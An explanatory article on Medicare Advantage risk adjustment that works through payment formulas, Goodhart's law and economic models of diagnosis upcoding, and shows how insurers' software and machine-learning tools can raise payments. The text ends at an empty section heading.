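# Medicare Advantage Risk Coding as a Case of AI Optimizing a Payment Measure

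## How a recorded diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare Advantage (MA) is the privately run part of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals mostly by the service. In MA, it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the insurer has to cover the member's care out of that money. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) pays the insurers and later audits them. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress. Its yearly report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), puts MA membership at 34.9 million in 2025, or 55% of the people who could join, and projects payments to insurers of $615 billion in 2026.

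CMS raises the monthly payment for members it expects to need more care and lowers it for those it expects to need less, a practice known as risk adjustment. It bases that expectation largely on the diagnoses that insurers submit, so a recorded diagnosis is worth money to an insurer. Insurers and their contractors search for diagnoses, some using machine learning, and the government responds by auditing medical records and changing the formula that sets each diagnosis's value. That formula has a few odd features, and most of the later disputes stem from one of them.

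### Why CMS does not pay a flat rate

Suppose CMS paid $12,000 a year for every member. An insurer whose members cost $6,000 each would keep the difference. An insurer that attracted people with cancer and heart failure would lose money on most of them and eventually leave the market. Insurers can avoid sicker people without refusing any applicants. CMS's *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report to Congress, gives the example of a plan that sets high copayments for specialist visits, which may discourage people who need specialists from enrolling.

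From 1985 to 1999, Medicare paid private plans a nearly flat rate, set at 95% of what traditional Medicare spent on the average person in the same county, on the theory that private plans would be more efficient. It adjusted the rate only for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution, which explain about 1% of the variation in spending between individuals. A plan could receive the same payment for two 70-year-old women in the same county even if one had heart failure and the other was healthy. The people who joined were healthier than average, so an arrangement that should have saved 5% raised Medicare's total spending.

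In 1997 Congress required Medicare to adjust its payments to plans for members' health. The first version, which began in 2000, used only the most serious main diagnosis from a member's hospital stays. It explained about 5.5% of the variation in members' costs, and a plan whose good outpatient care kept people out of the hospital appeared to have healthier members and received less. So in 2004 CMS began to also count diagnoses from doctors' offices and outpatient departments, and a revised version of that system is still in use. CMS reports that the current version explains between 12% and 19% of individual variation, depending on the group of people. This is less of a problem than it sounds because the aim is to get the average right over large groups, and an insurer with 100,000 members can tolerate large errors on individuals as long as they cancel out.

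The 2004 change made payment fairer, but it also made payable diagnoses much easier to produce. A diagnosis recorded in the notes of a routine visit could now count toward payment, whereas previously the patient had to be admitted to a hospital.

### From the clinical note to the risk score

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, uses the example of a 73-year-old man who lives at home and has type 2 diabetes and heart failure. Suppose his cardiologist examines him and writes "chronic systolic heart failure" in his record. Her office translates the phrase into I50.22, one of about 74,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, the standard American list of diagnoses. The office puts the code on its claim to the insurer, which sends the code to CMS in an encounter record, a short electronic description of the visit.

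CMS accepts the diagnosis only if it comes from a hospital stay, a hospital outpatient visit or a visit with a doctor or other health professional. The visit has to be face to face, which includes video but not phone calls, and the patient's medical record has to support the diagnosis. CMS checks the type of service first and audits only a sample of medical records later. MedPAC (2026) explains in a comment letter to CMS that one eligible procedure code on an outpatient or professional encounter is enough for every diagnosis on it to be accepted. For example, CMS can accept the man's diabetes diagnosis from a visit about his heart.

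CMS sorts all diagnosis codes into 266 hierarchical condition categories, or HCCs, which are groups of related diagnoses with similar costs. Only 115 of these categories affect payment, and they contain 7,770 codes, or 10.5% of the list, according to CMS's report. The man's code, I50.22, goes into HCC 226, which covers heart failure that is neither acute nor end-stage. The categories are called hierarchical because only the most severe of several related conditions counts toward payment. For example, a member with codes for both stage 3 and stage 4 kidney disease gets credit only for stage 4. Unrelated conditions that affect payment are added together.

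Each paying category has a coefficient, a number that CMS adds to the member's risk score. A score of 1.0 represents a person with average expected spending. The coefficients that CMS (2023) published still apply in 2026 and 2027. For someone over 65 who lives at home and has no Medicaid, stage 3 kidney disease adds 0.127, heart failure 0.360, stage 4 kidney disease 0.514, and cancer that has spread to the lungs, liver or brain 4.209. Age and sex also have coefficients (0.396 for a man aged 70 to 74). Certain pairs of conditions add an extra amount because having both costs more than the sum of the two, and the model also adjusts the score for people with many conditions. Coefficients vary by group too. Morbid obesity adds 0.186 for the group above, but 0.300 for people over 65 who live at home and have full Medicaid benefits.

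CMS anticipated the incentive to record more diagnoses, and several of its ten principles for the categories are meant to weaken it. Vague codes go into lower-paying groups, and repeating a code or adding a near-duplicate doesn't increase the payment. Principle 10 excludes "discretionary" categories from payment, meaning those in which insurers or doctors have a lot of latitude over whether to record the condition. But CMS weighs Principle 10 against predictive power, since leaving out a loosely defined condition can make the predictions worse. CMS allows no exceptions to another principle, under which no category may have a negative weight and a more severe condition may never pay less than a milder one in the same hierarchy. This rule is reasonable, because nobody should lose money for keeping a complete record, but it means that one more diagnosis can raise a risk score or leave it unchanged,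 never lower it. An insurer that searches for diagnoses therefore risks only the cost of the search and, if a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, trouble with the auditors.

### One member's payment, with and without one more diagnosis

CMS multiplies the score by a base rate set through bidding. Each plan bids the amount it says it needs to cover a person of average health. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark for the county, which by law lies between 95% and 115% of what traditional Medicare spends per person there (higher for plans with good quality ratings). According to MedPAC, almost every plan bids below its benchmark and keeps a share of the difference, typically 65% or 70%, as a rebate. Plans must use the rebate for extra benefits such as dental care or lower copayments, though part of it goes to administration and profit. The bid and the rebate together make up the base rate.

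The calculation is then:

payment = base rate × (sum of coefficients ÷ normalization factor) × (1 − coding pattern adjustment)

Average risk scores in traditional Medicare change after the year for which CMS built the model, so CMS divides every score by a normalization factor that brings the average back to 1.0. The factor is 1.067 for 2026 and, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), 1.079 for 2027.

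The coding pattern adjustment is a cut to all MA risk scores, meant to offset coding intensity, which is the amount by which MA scores exceed what the same people's scores would be in traditional Medicare, for whatever reason. The adjustment began in 2010 at 3.41%. Congress set a minimum of about 4.9% from 2014, rising to 5.9% by 2018, where it stays until CMS builds a risk model on MA data. CMS may make a larger cut than the minimum but never has, and it will apply the minimum again in 2027.

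The table shows the man from KFF's example in 2026, in a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average person. The right-hand column includes morbid obesity, found in a review of his records. MA plans document this condition more often than traditional Medicare does.

| | Two conditions recorded | Morbid obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications (HCC 37) | 0.166 | 0.166 |
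| Heart failure (HCC 226) | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity (HCC 48) | none | 0.186 |
| Sum of coefficients | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Divided by 1.067 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| After the 5.9% cut | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |
| Payment per month | $912 | $1,076 |

The additional diagnosis raises the annual payment by $1,968, or 18%. With the 2027 normalization factor and the same base rate, the increase would be $1,947. The man's health is the same in both columns. He is obese in this example, so the added diagnosis is accurate, but he may or may not get any treatment for it.

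Without the 5.9% cut, the left-hand payment would be $11,629. A plan that records exactly what a doctor in traditional Medicare would record therefore receives $686 less than the model's prediction for this man, while a plan that finds one more condition comes out well ahead even after the cut. Because the cut takes the same share from both plans, it can lower the average payment, but it also penalizes plans that code with restraint.

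### The yearly reset

CMS calculates each year's risk score from the previous year's diagnoses, so diagnoses from 2025 set payments for 2026. Each member's list of conditions starts empty every January, and an older diagnosis counts toward the next year's payment only if someone records it again during the year.

This affects the payment for the man in the example more than his obesity does. If no record from an eligible visit lists his heart failure in a given year, his plan loses the 0.360 for the condition and the 0.112 for its combination with diabetes. At the 2026 rates, the plan's payment for him falls by $4,995, to $5,948, even though his heart has not improved. Even permanent conditions must be recorded again each year. The loss of a leg, for example, has a coefficient of 0.598, worth about $6,300 at the same base rate.

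The annual reset is defensible because people recover from some illnesses, and a condition that no clinician had reason to mention for a year may not be costing much. But CMS has the authority to use two or more years of diagnoses, and MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that it use two. Under the current system, an insurer has a reason to make sure that every chronically ill member sees a clinician at least once a year, which may benefit the member, and that the clinician records every condition.

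### Where the coefficients come from

CMS estimates the coefficients from people in traditional Medicare, for whom it has complete records of both diagnoses and spending. It uses diagnoses from one year and spending from the next to estimate how much additional spending goes with each category. It then divides those dollar amounts by average spending to get coefficients such as 0.360. The current model uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. CMS proposed newer data for 2027 but, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), kept the current model to give insurers more time to adjust to it.

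Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every diagnosis. Medicare pays them and hospital outpatient departments mainly by procedure, so a claim needs only the diagnoses that justify the service. Inpatient stays are different because Medicare pays for them partly by diagnosis. MedPAC notes that when a condition goes unrecorded, the model attributes its cost to other variables.

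In an invented example, 80 of 100 people in traditional Medicare cost $10,000 a year each, and the other 20 have a condition that raises their cost to $12,000. Doctors record the condition for only ten of the 20. Those ten cost $12,000 on average, and the remaining 90, who include the ten unrecorded cases, cost $10,222 on average. The model therefore sets a base amount of $10,222 for everyone and a coefficient worth $1,778 for the recorded condition. It predicts total spending of $1,040,000 for these 100 people, which matches their actual spending.

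Suppose an insurer enrolls a matching group of 100 people and records the condition in all 20 who have it. The formula pays $1,057,778 for care that still costs $1,040,000, even though every diagnosis is true. The base amount already included the cost of the ten missed cases, so the insurer collects it twice, once through the base amount and again through the coefficient. In practice, unrecorded cases are probably milder than recorded ones, which would widen the gap.

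Medicare will overpay even an honest insurer that records diagnoses more thoroughly than traditional Medicare does, because the payment coefficients are correct only when diagnoses are recorded at the rate usual in traditional Medicare. Arguments about whether MA diagnoses are accurate often overlook this. MedPAC estimates that the remaining difference in coding between MA and traditional Medicare, from all causes and after the 5.9% cut, will add $22 billion to payments in 2026.

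One remedy would be to estimate the coefficients from MA members instead. CMS has been studying this, but as of its 2024 report it had not finished assessing the cost data that insurers submit.

### How an MA diagnosis reaches CMS

The cardiologist's visit is the ordinary route, and it is the one that most resembles traditional Medicare. MA insurers have others.

A health risk assessment (HRA) is a questionnaire or visit, often in the member's home, that records the conditions a member has. The insurer can submit those conditions for payment even if the member receives no treatment for them that year. KFF finds that insurers often offer members rewards for completing an HRA.

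In a chart review, the insurer or a contractor searches existing medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for diagnoses missing from the claims. The review is "linked" if the insurer ties what it finds to a specific recorded visit, and "unlinked" if it does not. For unlinked reviews, CMS lacks the information to check whether the diagnosis came from an eligible visit, and it has relied on insurers' attestations that their data are accurate. MedPAC estimates that about 42% of chart reviews in 2023 were unlinked. From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from unlinked reviews, except for members who switch insurers.

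According to KFF's analysis, chart reviews add diagnoses that raise the payment for one in six MA members. Traditional Medicare has no equivalent, and its diagnoses come only from the claims that doctors and hospitals submit. The added diagnoses therefore count toward MA members' risk scores but are absent from the data used to estimate the coefficients, as with the insurer that has 20 recorded cases in the toy calculation.

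Medicare wants to pay for a member's expected need for care, which is the target. It cannot observe that need directly, so it uses recorded diagnoses as a proxy. In traditional Medicare, the proxy predicts the target fairly well and nobody earns much by recording more diagnoses, whereas MA insurers earn a good deal by doing so. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it.

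## Why paying for diagnoses weakens them as a measure of health

A diagnosis that raises payment can mislead CMS in three ways. The patient may have the condition in so mild a form that it adds little to the cost of care. The insurer may submit a diagnosis that the medical record does not support. Or the record may support the diagnosis even though the patient does not have the condition. For example, a nurse on a home visit might run a quick screening test for blocked leg arteries and record the disease after a positive result, when a proper scan would have found nothing.

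CMS's auditors compare diagnoses with medical records, so they can catch a diagnosis that the record does not support. They would miss the nurse's mistake, because the code matches the record, and finding it would take a second examination of the patient. Even a second examination would not help with the mild case, because that patient has the condition and the error is in how much CMS pays for it.

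In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2015) ask whether a person has diabetes in a year when their blood sugar moves back and forth across the diagnostic threshold. The American Diabetes Association may also change that threshold someday. An insurer that submits the diagnosis after one high reading has reported a real test result, but the patient probably costs about as much as someone just below the threshold.

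Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for all coding intensity, from extra diagnostic services that patients value to fraud, because the excess public spending is the same whether or not the coding is legal. A narrower meaning that covers only false or unsupported diagnoses is more useful here, because much overpayment involves no such diagnoses.

### Thirty patients and no false diagnosis

In a hypothetical example, ten people in traditional Medicare have a certain condition on record, and each costs $5,000 a year more than similar people without it. CMS therefore adds $5,000 to the yearly payment for anyone with the diagnosis. An MA plan enrolls ten people just like them, plus 20 people with a milder form that adds only $1,000 each to the cost of care. Doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded the milder form, but the plan records all 30 cases. CMS pays the plan an extra $150,000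 for conditions that add $70,000 to its costs.

All 30 diagnoses are true, so an auditor with unlimited time would find nothing to object to. The $80,000 estimate of the overpayment is, if anything, too low, because it does not include the effect of the double counting described earlier.

The plan's records now show more accurately who has the condition, since they list all 30 people instead of ten, but they are a worse guide to cost. The diagnosis used to indicate $5,000 of extra spending, and in this plan it now indicates $2,333 on average. CMS could lower the payment per diagnosis to $2,333, which would make this plan's total payment correct. But a second plan that still recorded only its ten severe cases would then get $23,333 for $50,000 of care, and it would have to search for mild cases too.

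### Where Goodhart's law fits, and where it doesn't

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and people have since extended his law to several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In all four, optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who picks the cases with the highest proxy also picks those with large errors. CMS has mostly dealt with this problem because it estimates coefficients from actual spending, so they already allow for the ordinary unreliability of diagnoses. The problem returns if an insurer can attract members whose scores overstate their costs, but that happens through enrollment rather than coding.

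The *extremal* variant arises when someone pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The 20 mild patients are an example. CMS estimated the $5,000 figure from a population in which doctors recorded only the severe cases, so it had no data on what the diagnosis would mean once someone recorded the mild ones too.

*Causal* Goodhart effects occur when someone intervenes in the chain that connects the goal to the proxy. In Medicare Advantage, the chain runs from the illness to the medical record to the submitted code. An insurer that submits an unsupported diagnosis changes the code without changing the illness or the record. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. The nurse with the screening test intervened one step earlier, in the record. An audit compares the code with the record, so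 it doesn't catch errors that were already in the record.

The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator pays for the proxy, and the other party raises it by changing something the regulator had overlooked because it used to be constant. In MA, insurers change the effort put into finding diagnoses, which hardly figures in the traditional Medicare data behind the coefficients. Of the four variants, this one matches MA most closely. It covers the mild case, the unsupported code and the false entry in the record, as long as the insurer's incentive lies behind them.

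The Medicare case still doesn't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's categories exactly. They note that the variants often occur together, and the 30-patient example is both adversarial, because of who acted, and extremal, because of what went wrong. A bigger difference is that the regulator in their basic model selects for high values of the proxy, as a school might select students with high test scores. CMS wants accurate risk scores, and only the insurer gains from raising them. "Collapse", their word for what happens to the relationship between the proxy and the goal, is also too strong for the mild patients. These patients cost $1,000 more than people without the condition, so the diagnosis still carries information about cost, although CMS pays too much for it.

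In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between goal and proxy occur. Their theorem is not about Medicare, but it might matter there because payment coefficients vary so widely between diagnoses. In the plan from the earlier payment example, a mistaken diagnosis of morbid obesity would cost CMS $1,968, while a mistaken diagnosis of cancer that has spread to the lungs would cost it about $44,500. An insurer that looks for the best-paying diagnoses first is therefore searching among those for which a mistake costs CMS the most.

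### How far a plan will go

None of these variants predicts how many extra diagnoses a plan will record. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, offer a model that does. They build on strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory about people who change their data to get a better result from an algorithm. In their version, a health plan chooses the share of members for whom it reports a given diagnosis. Call that share x, and call the true share d*. The plan picks x to maximize

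R(x) − λ · c(x − d*)

R(x) is the payment, which rises with x at a steady or slowing rate. The function c is the cost of reporting more than the truth, which is zero at the true rate and rises faster the further the plan goes above it. The number λ (lambda), which Chang and colleagues call the gaming deterrence parameter, scales that cost for each plan. A plan with a low λ is more willing to inflate its reported rate. A low λ might reflect a low cost of searching for diagnoses, little fear of penalties or few scruples, and the model does not distinguish among them.

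The simplest version sets R(x) = x and c(x) = x². One more unit of x then always brings in one more unit of payment, while its cost is 2λ(x − d*), which grows as the plan moves away from the truth. The plan stops where the two are equal:

x − d* = 1/(2λ)

A plan with a λ of 10 reports 5 percentage points more than the truth. If better software halves its costs, λ falls to 5 and the excess doubles to 10 points. The excess doesn't depend on members' health, so plans with the same λ inflate by the same number of points whether their members are healthy or sick.

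The exact doubling depends on the squared cost, which is only a convenient choice. If costs rose with the cube of the excess, halving λ would raise the excess by about 41%. Halving λ raises the excess under any cost function that Chang and colleagues allow, unless the plan has already reported the diagnosis for everyone. Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that the damage grows with the power directed at optimizing the proxy, which is why they consider AI especially important.

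CMS's 5.9% cut to MA risk scores does little to weaken this incentive. It lowers the reward for each extra diagnosis by the same percentage, so in the simple version the excess at a λ of 10 falls from 5 points to 4.7. Geruso and Layton reach the same conclusion with a different model. They find that a regulator can recover the overpayment by deducting a fixed amount from every score, but insurers still gain just as much from each extra diagnosis.

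The cost of inflating also varies by diagnosis. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives each diagnosis its own cost parameter, and the cost again rises with the square of the excess. If diagnoses do not affect one another's costs, each one's excess equals its coefficient divided by its cost parameter. The overpayment is the excess times the coefficient, so it is proportional to the coefficient squared. Halving a coefficient therefore removes three quarters of the overpayment for that diagnosis.

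Kaur and colleagues find that it is generally a mistake for CMS to drop whichever diagnoses are easiest to inflate. An easily inflated diagnosis can be worth keeping if it predicts spending well and the other diagnoses in the formula are about as easy to inflate. Dropping it makes more sense when another diagnosis carries much of the same information and is harder to inflate.

In their model, all insurers face the same costs and inflate by the same amount, so a flat deduction could cancel the overpayment. Chang and colleagues let λ differ between plans, so a flat deduction would penalize plans that inflate less, as the 5.9% cut does.

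### Why a high recorded rate does not prove gaming

Chang and colleagues give an example with two plans. The first has fairly healthy members and a low λ, and the second has sicker members and a λ three times as high.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the condition (d*) | 5% | 12% |
| Deterrence (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| Excess, 1/(2λ) | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Recorded rate (x) | 10% | 13.7% |
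| Share of recorded diagnoses that are excess | 50% | 12% |
| Lowest λ consistent with the recorded rate | 5 | 3.66 |

Half of Plan 1's diagnoses are excess, compared with about one in eight of Plan 2's. But an auditor who sees only the recorded rates would target Plan 2, because it reports the condition more often.

The auditor can't work out λ from the recorded rate alone, because the true rate is also unknown. Plan 1's recorded rate of 10% fits a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10, but it fits a true rate of 9% and a λ of 50 equally well. As the true rate approaches 10%, λ goes to infinity, because the plan is then reporting the truth. If nobody in the plan has the condition, every diagnosis is false and λ is 5. The recorded rate therefore sets a minimum for λ but no maximum. The minimums in the table can't be used to compare the plans either, since they make Plan 2 look less deterred than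 Plan 1.

Under some assumptions, an auditor can rank the plans by λ. If two plans covered exactly the same people, the one with the lower λ would report more diagnoses. For example, Plan 1 would report the condition for 17% of Plan 2's members, while Plan 2 reports it for 13.7%. Nobody can observe how Plan 1 would code Plan 2's members, so Chang and colleagues estimate it, much as a medical researcher estimates how patients on one drug would have fared on another. They use each plan's data to predict how often it would report the diagnosis for people with given characteristics, then compare the predictions for every pair of plans and sort the plans by the results. The ranking depends only on which plan in each pair would report more, so estimation errors don't change it as long as they are smaller than the real gap between the two plans. CMS could then start its audits with the plans that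 would report the most diagnoses.

The assumptions are demanding. All plans must face the same payment rule and the same basic cost function. The data must include everything that affects both which plan a person joins and whether the person gets the diagnosis, and every kind of person must have some chance of joining every plan. The background data must also be truthful, which is a problem in MA because much of what CMS knows about a member's earlier health comes from diagnoses that insurers submitted. Finally, any reporting above the true rate must be gaming, so a plan whose doctors are better at spotting a disease would move up the list.

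Even a perfect ranking would only put plans in order, so some plan would come first even in a year when every plan was nearly honest. Chang and colleagues sketch a way to test whether a plan exceeds a set amount of inflation, but the test requires knowing how fast payments and costs rise, and they doubt that anyone knows this for Medicare diagnoses. They also worry about unfair accusations and suggest running the method alongside existing audits for a while without acting on its results.

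### Tests on simulated and real data

Chang and colleagues first tested the ranking on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They created 20 plans with 500 members each, chose every plan's λ by hand and set the true rate of the condition at around 5%. They also varied how much healthier the members of the aggressive plans were, using 11 levels of difference and ten datasets for each level. The task was to find the five most aggressive plans in as few audits as possible.

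At the second-highest level of health difference between plans, seven audits guided by the best method found 86% of those five plans on average. Seven audits guided by a method that looks for statistical outliers found 52%, and seven random audits would find 35%. Ranking plans by their recorded rates did worse than chance once the health differences were large. Averaged over every possible number of audits, this ranking found 30% of the worst offenders, compared with 47% for a random order and 84% for the best method. The best method lost its advantage when all plans had equally healthy members, finding 61% compared with 65% for the outlier method.

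These are good results, but Chang and colleagues built the simulated data to meet the causal assumptions. They also chose the λ values so that ranking by recorded rates would work when plans had similar members and fail when they did not. The simulation confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold for insurers.

The test on real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues lacked claims from private insurers, so they used traditional Medicare claims and treated each state as a plan. They took 37,893 people with a claim in 2018, adjusted for age, sex, race and that year's diagnoses, and ranked the states by how often doctors diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. They had no true ranking to check against, so they looked for correlations between their ranking and 104 statistics about each state's health care.

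Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits a common suspicion that they inflate diagnoses. The strongest was 0.29, with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers that are for-profit (p = 0.036). The ratio of for-profit to nonprofit hospitals came next at 0.27 (p = 0.053), and the other three had p-values above 0.10. With 104 statistics tested, about five would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Traditional Medicare's payments to doctors outside hospitals also depend on procedures, so the usual motive for inflating a diabetes diagnosis is mostly absent there, although Chang and colleagues reason that these doctors gain from adding diagnoses because Medicare pays them by the service. The test included no MA plans, so it provides very little evidence about them.

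### Using deaths to detect false diagnoses

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tries to estimate how many of an insurer's diagnoses are false, which a ranking cannot show. The method relies on the fact that only a real disease affects a patient's health. Suppose a condition raises the chance of dying within the year by 20 percentage points in traditional Medicare. If an insurer's members with that diagnosis are only 15 points more likely to die than similar members without it, the missing 5 points suggest that a quarter of the diagnoses are false.

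Zapzalka and colleagues applied the idea to 166,539 people who moved from traditional Medicare in 2018 to an MA plan in 2019. Studying people who switched avoids the problem of untruthful background data, because their earlier diagnoses came from traditional Medicare. For two conditions that did not affect payment, the estimated rate of false diagnoses was close to zero, as expected if insurers have no reason to invent them. For two that did affect payment, one of them protein-calorie malnutrition, the rate was clearly above zero. For one condition that affected payment, they also estimated the rate separately by insurer, with the smaller insurers grouped together, and found it significantly above zero in two of the five groups.

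This is better evidence than the comparison of states, since it concerns actual MA insurers and has a built-in check. But the method can count true mild cases as false diagnoses, because Zapzalka and colleagues assume that, for people with the same recorded background, a condition is as deadly in MA as in traditional Medicare. In the example of the 30 patients, if the severe form raises the risk of death by 20 points and the mild form by 4, the average increase is 9.3 points rather than 20. The method would then count about 53% of the diagnoses as false when none are. The check against conditions that don't affect payment cannot rule out this error, because an insurer that searches only for diagnoses that raise its payment will find extra mild cases only of the conditions that do affect payment.

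### Missed diagnoses and changes in care

Doctors in traditional Medicare miss or don't record many real conditions, and an insurer that searches harder will find some of them. Chang and colleagues leave this out by assuming that each plan starts out reporting diagnoses at the true rate, so cheaper searching can only add incorrect ones. Zapzalka and colleagues likewise assume that an insurer reports a condition for everyone who has it.

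A small change to the model shows the difference this makes. Suppose 20% of a plan's members have a condition, doctors record it for 12% in ordinary care, and the plan faces the same squared cost as before, now measured from that 12%. With a λ of 10, the plan reports 17%, and if it finds real cases first, every added diagnosis corrects an omission. When the cost of searching halves, the plan reports 22%. Three of the five new points are real cases and two are false. A real search would not find all the true cases before adding false ones, but a falling cost would still correct omissions for a while and then begin to add errors.

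Adding missed diagnoses does not make the payment correct if the added cases are mild, like the 20 patients in the earlier example. Cheaper searches for missed diagnoses can therefore make medical records more complete while increasing overpayments.

Searching for diagnoses can also help patients. If a search turns up untreated kidney disease and a doctor starts treating it, the patient's later health may improve. Chang and colleagues leave this out by holding the true rate fixed and ignoring differences in quality of care, but Geruso and Layton allow for it. In their model, insurers compete for members and spend money on finding diagnoses, which members may value. Suppose the last dollar an insurer spends on searching brings in 60 cents of extra payment. The insurer will keep spending until that dollar is worth only 40 cents to its members, because CMS covers the other 60.

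Geruso and Layton reject complete recording of diagnoses as the standard for judging insurers, although many doctors use it. Finding every condition costs money, and past some point the money would do more good elsewhere. They cannot say where that point lies because they have no data on what the searching costs or what patients would pay for it. The benefit of recording a diagnosis also depends on whether anyone treating the patient learns of it. They note that after a chart review, the insurer may be the only one who knows which diagnoses the review added.

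## How software finds diagnoses that raise payment

An insurer with a million members can't pay someone to read every chart and visit every home, so it uses software to decide where to look. Some tools predict which members have a condition that nobody has recorded this year. Others search old medical records, alert doctors to possible diagnoses, or draft visit notes and suggest codes. A coder or clinician should confirm each diagnosis before it goes to CMS. But the software influences which members and conditions they review, which can raise payments even if every confirmed diagnosis is true.

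### Predicting a missing diagnosis

The simplest tool needs no machine learning. Because of the yearly reset, the insurer compares a member's recorded conditions from last year with this year's and flags any that are missing from this year's list. The industry calls this "recapture". A "suspect" is a condition that a member probably has but nobody has recorded. DeepScribe's *HCC Code Capture Intelligence for Value-Based Care*, a sales page for note-writing software, advertises a higher recapture rate and an automated list of suspects.

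To find suspected diagnoses, a model uses a member's prescriptions, test results and past claims. A member who fills prescriptions for insulin but has no diabetes on record is an easy case. In harder cases, the model estimates the probability of a diagnosis from how often coders or clinicians confirmed it in earlier members with similar data. The insurer ranks members by that probability, or by that probability multiplied by the payment for the diagnosis, and sends the top of the list to chart reviewers, home-visit nurses or the members' own doctors. It submits nothing to CMS at this stage, because a diagnosis must come from a visit.

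A model trained on confirmations predicts what reviewers tend to confirm, which isn't quite the same as predicting who is ill. If some nurses confirm a condition too readily, the model will rate similar members as more likely to have it, and the nurses will see more of those members.

A doctor confirming a diagnosis suggested by software also needs information that the software didn't use. Suppose 70 of every 100 people on a certain drug take it for an irregular heartbeat, and the rest take it for something else. A model whose only input is the drug correctly gives each of them a 70% chance of having an irregular heartbeat. But if a doctor diagnoses all 100 with the condition only because they take the drug, 30 of the diagnoses are false.

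### Searching old charts

In a chart review, the software searches visit notes, hospital letters and test reports for diagnoses. Older programs matched phrases and often made mistakes, because "heart failure" also appears in "no sign of heart failure" and "mother died of heart failure". Language models are much better at distinguishing such phrases from a diagnosis of the patient. For each possible diagnosis, the software can return a code, the supporting passage and a confidence score. A coder who has never met the patient reads the passage and accepts or rejects the code. The insurer then submits the accepted codes to CMS in a chart review record.

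Showing the coder only one passage saves time but can hide context. A note from March might list chronic lung disease, while a normal breathing test in June casts doubt on the diagnosis. Even if the software extracts the March passage perfectly, a coder who sees nothing else would accept the code.

### When a chart is worth reviewing

Even if software never misreads a chart, someone has to tell it which conditions to look for, which charts to start with and when to stop. An insurer that wants revenue will have it look for conditions that raise payment. High blood pressure without complications is common and dangerous if untreated, but it adds nothing to the payment, so an insurer searching for revenue would skip it.

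The software ranks charts by the probability of finding a diagnosis and by how much that diagnosis pays. In the plan from the earlier payment example, heart failure alone adds about $3,810 a year and morbid obesity $1,968. A chart with a 3% chance of unrecorded heart failure is therefore worth $114 on average, so it ranks above a chart with a 5% chance of unrecorded morbid obesity, which is worth $98.

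The insurer should stop when the next chart costs more to review than it brings in. It reviews a chart if

probability of finding a diagnosis × payment for the diagnosis > cost of the review

Suppose an insurer is searching 100,000 charts for one condition that pays $2,000 a year. Its software sorts the charts into four groups.

| Chance of finding the diagnosis | Charts | Average payment per chart reviewed | Diagnoses in the group |
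|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,000 | $400 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 15,000 | $80 | 600 |
| 1% | 40,000 | $20 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | $2 | 40 |

If a review costs $50, the cutoff is a 2.5% chance. The insurer reviews the 20,000 charts in the top two groups for $1 million and finds 1,600 diagnoses worth $3.2 million. If software cuts the cost to $5, the cutoff drops to 0.25%, so the insurer reviews 60,000 charts for $300,000 and finds 2,000 diagnoses worth $4 million. It spends less on reviews and earns more, even though the additional 40,000 charts contain only 400 diagnoses.

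The example so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly add the condition in one of every 200 charts, and that the insurer expects to keep the money. These mistakes alone would bring in an average of $10 per chart, twice the $5 cost of a review. The insurer would then gain by reviewing all 100,000 charts, and could expect to gain even from reviewing the chart of a patient who certainly doesn't have the condition.

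At $50 a review, the insurer would still stop after 20,000 charts, and it would submit 1,600 true diagnoses and 100 false ones. At $5, it submits 2,040 true diagnoses and 500 false ones. The share that is false rises from 6% to 20%, although the reviewers are just as accurate. Of the 840 diagnoses that the cheaper reviews add, 400 are false.

If the insurer expected to repay every false diagnosis, the bottom group would again be worth only $2 a chart, and the insurer would not search those charts. So the cutoff depends on the cost of searching, which AI reduces, and on how likely the insurer thinks it is that someone will catch the false diagnoses.

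The way an insurer pays its reviewers also affects their incentives. A contractor that takes a share of the extra payments gains from every diagnosis it adds and nothing from those it removes, whereas one paid a fixed fee per chart has no direct stake in what it finds. Bonuses can give doctors the same incentive to add diagnoses.

### Prompts to clinicians

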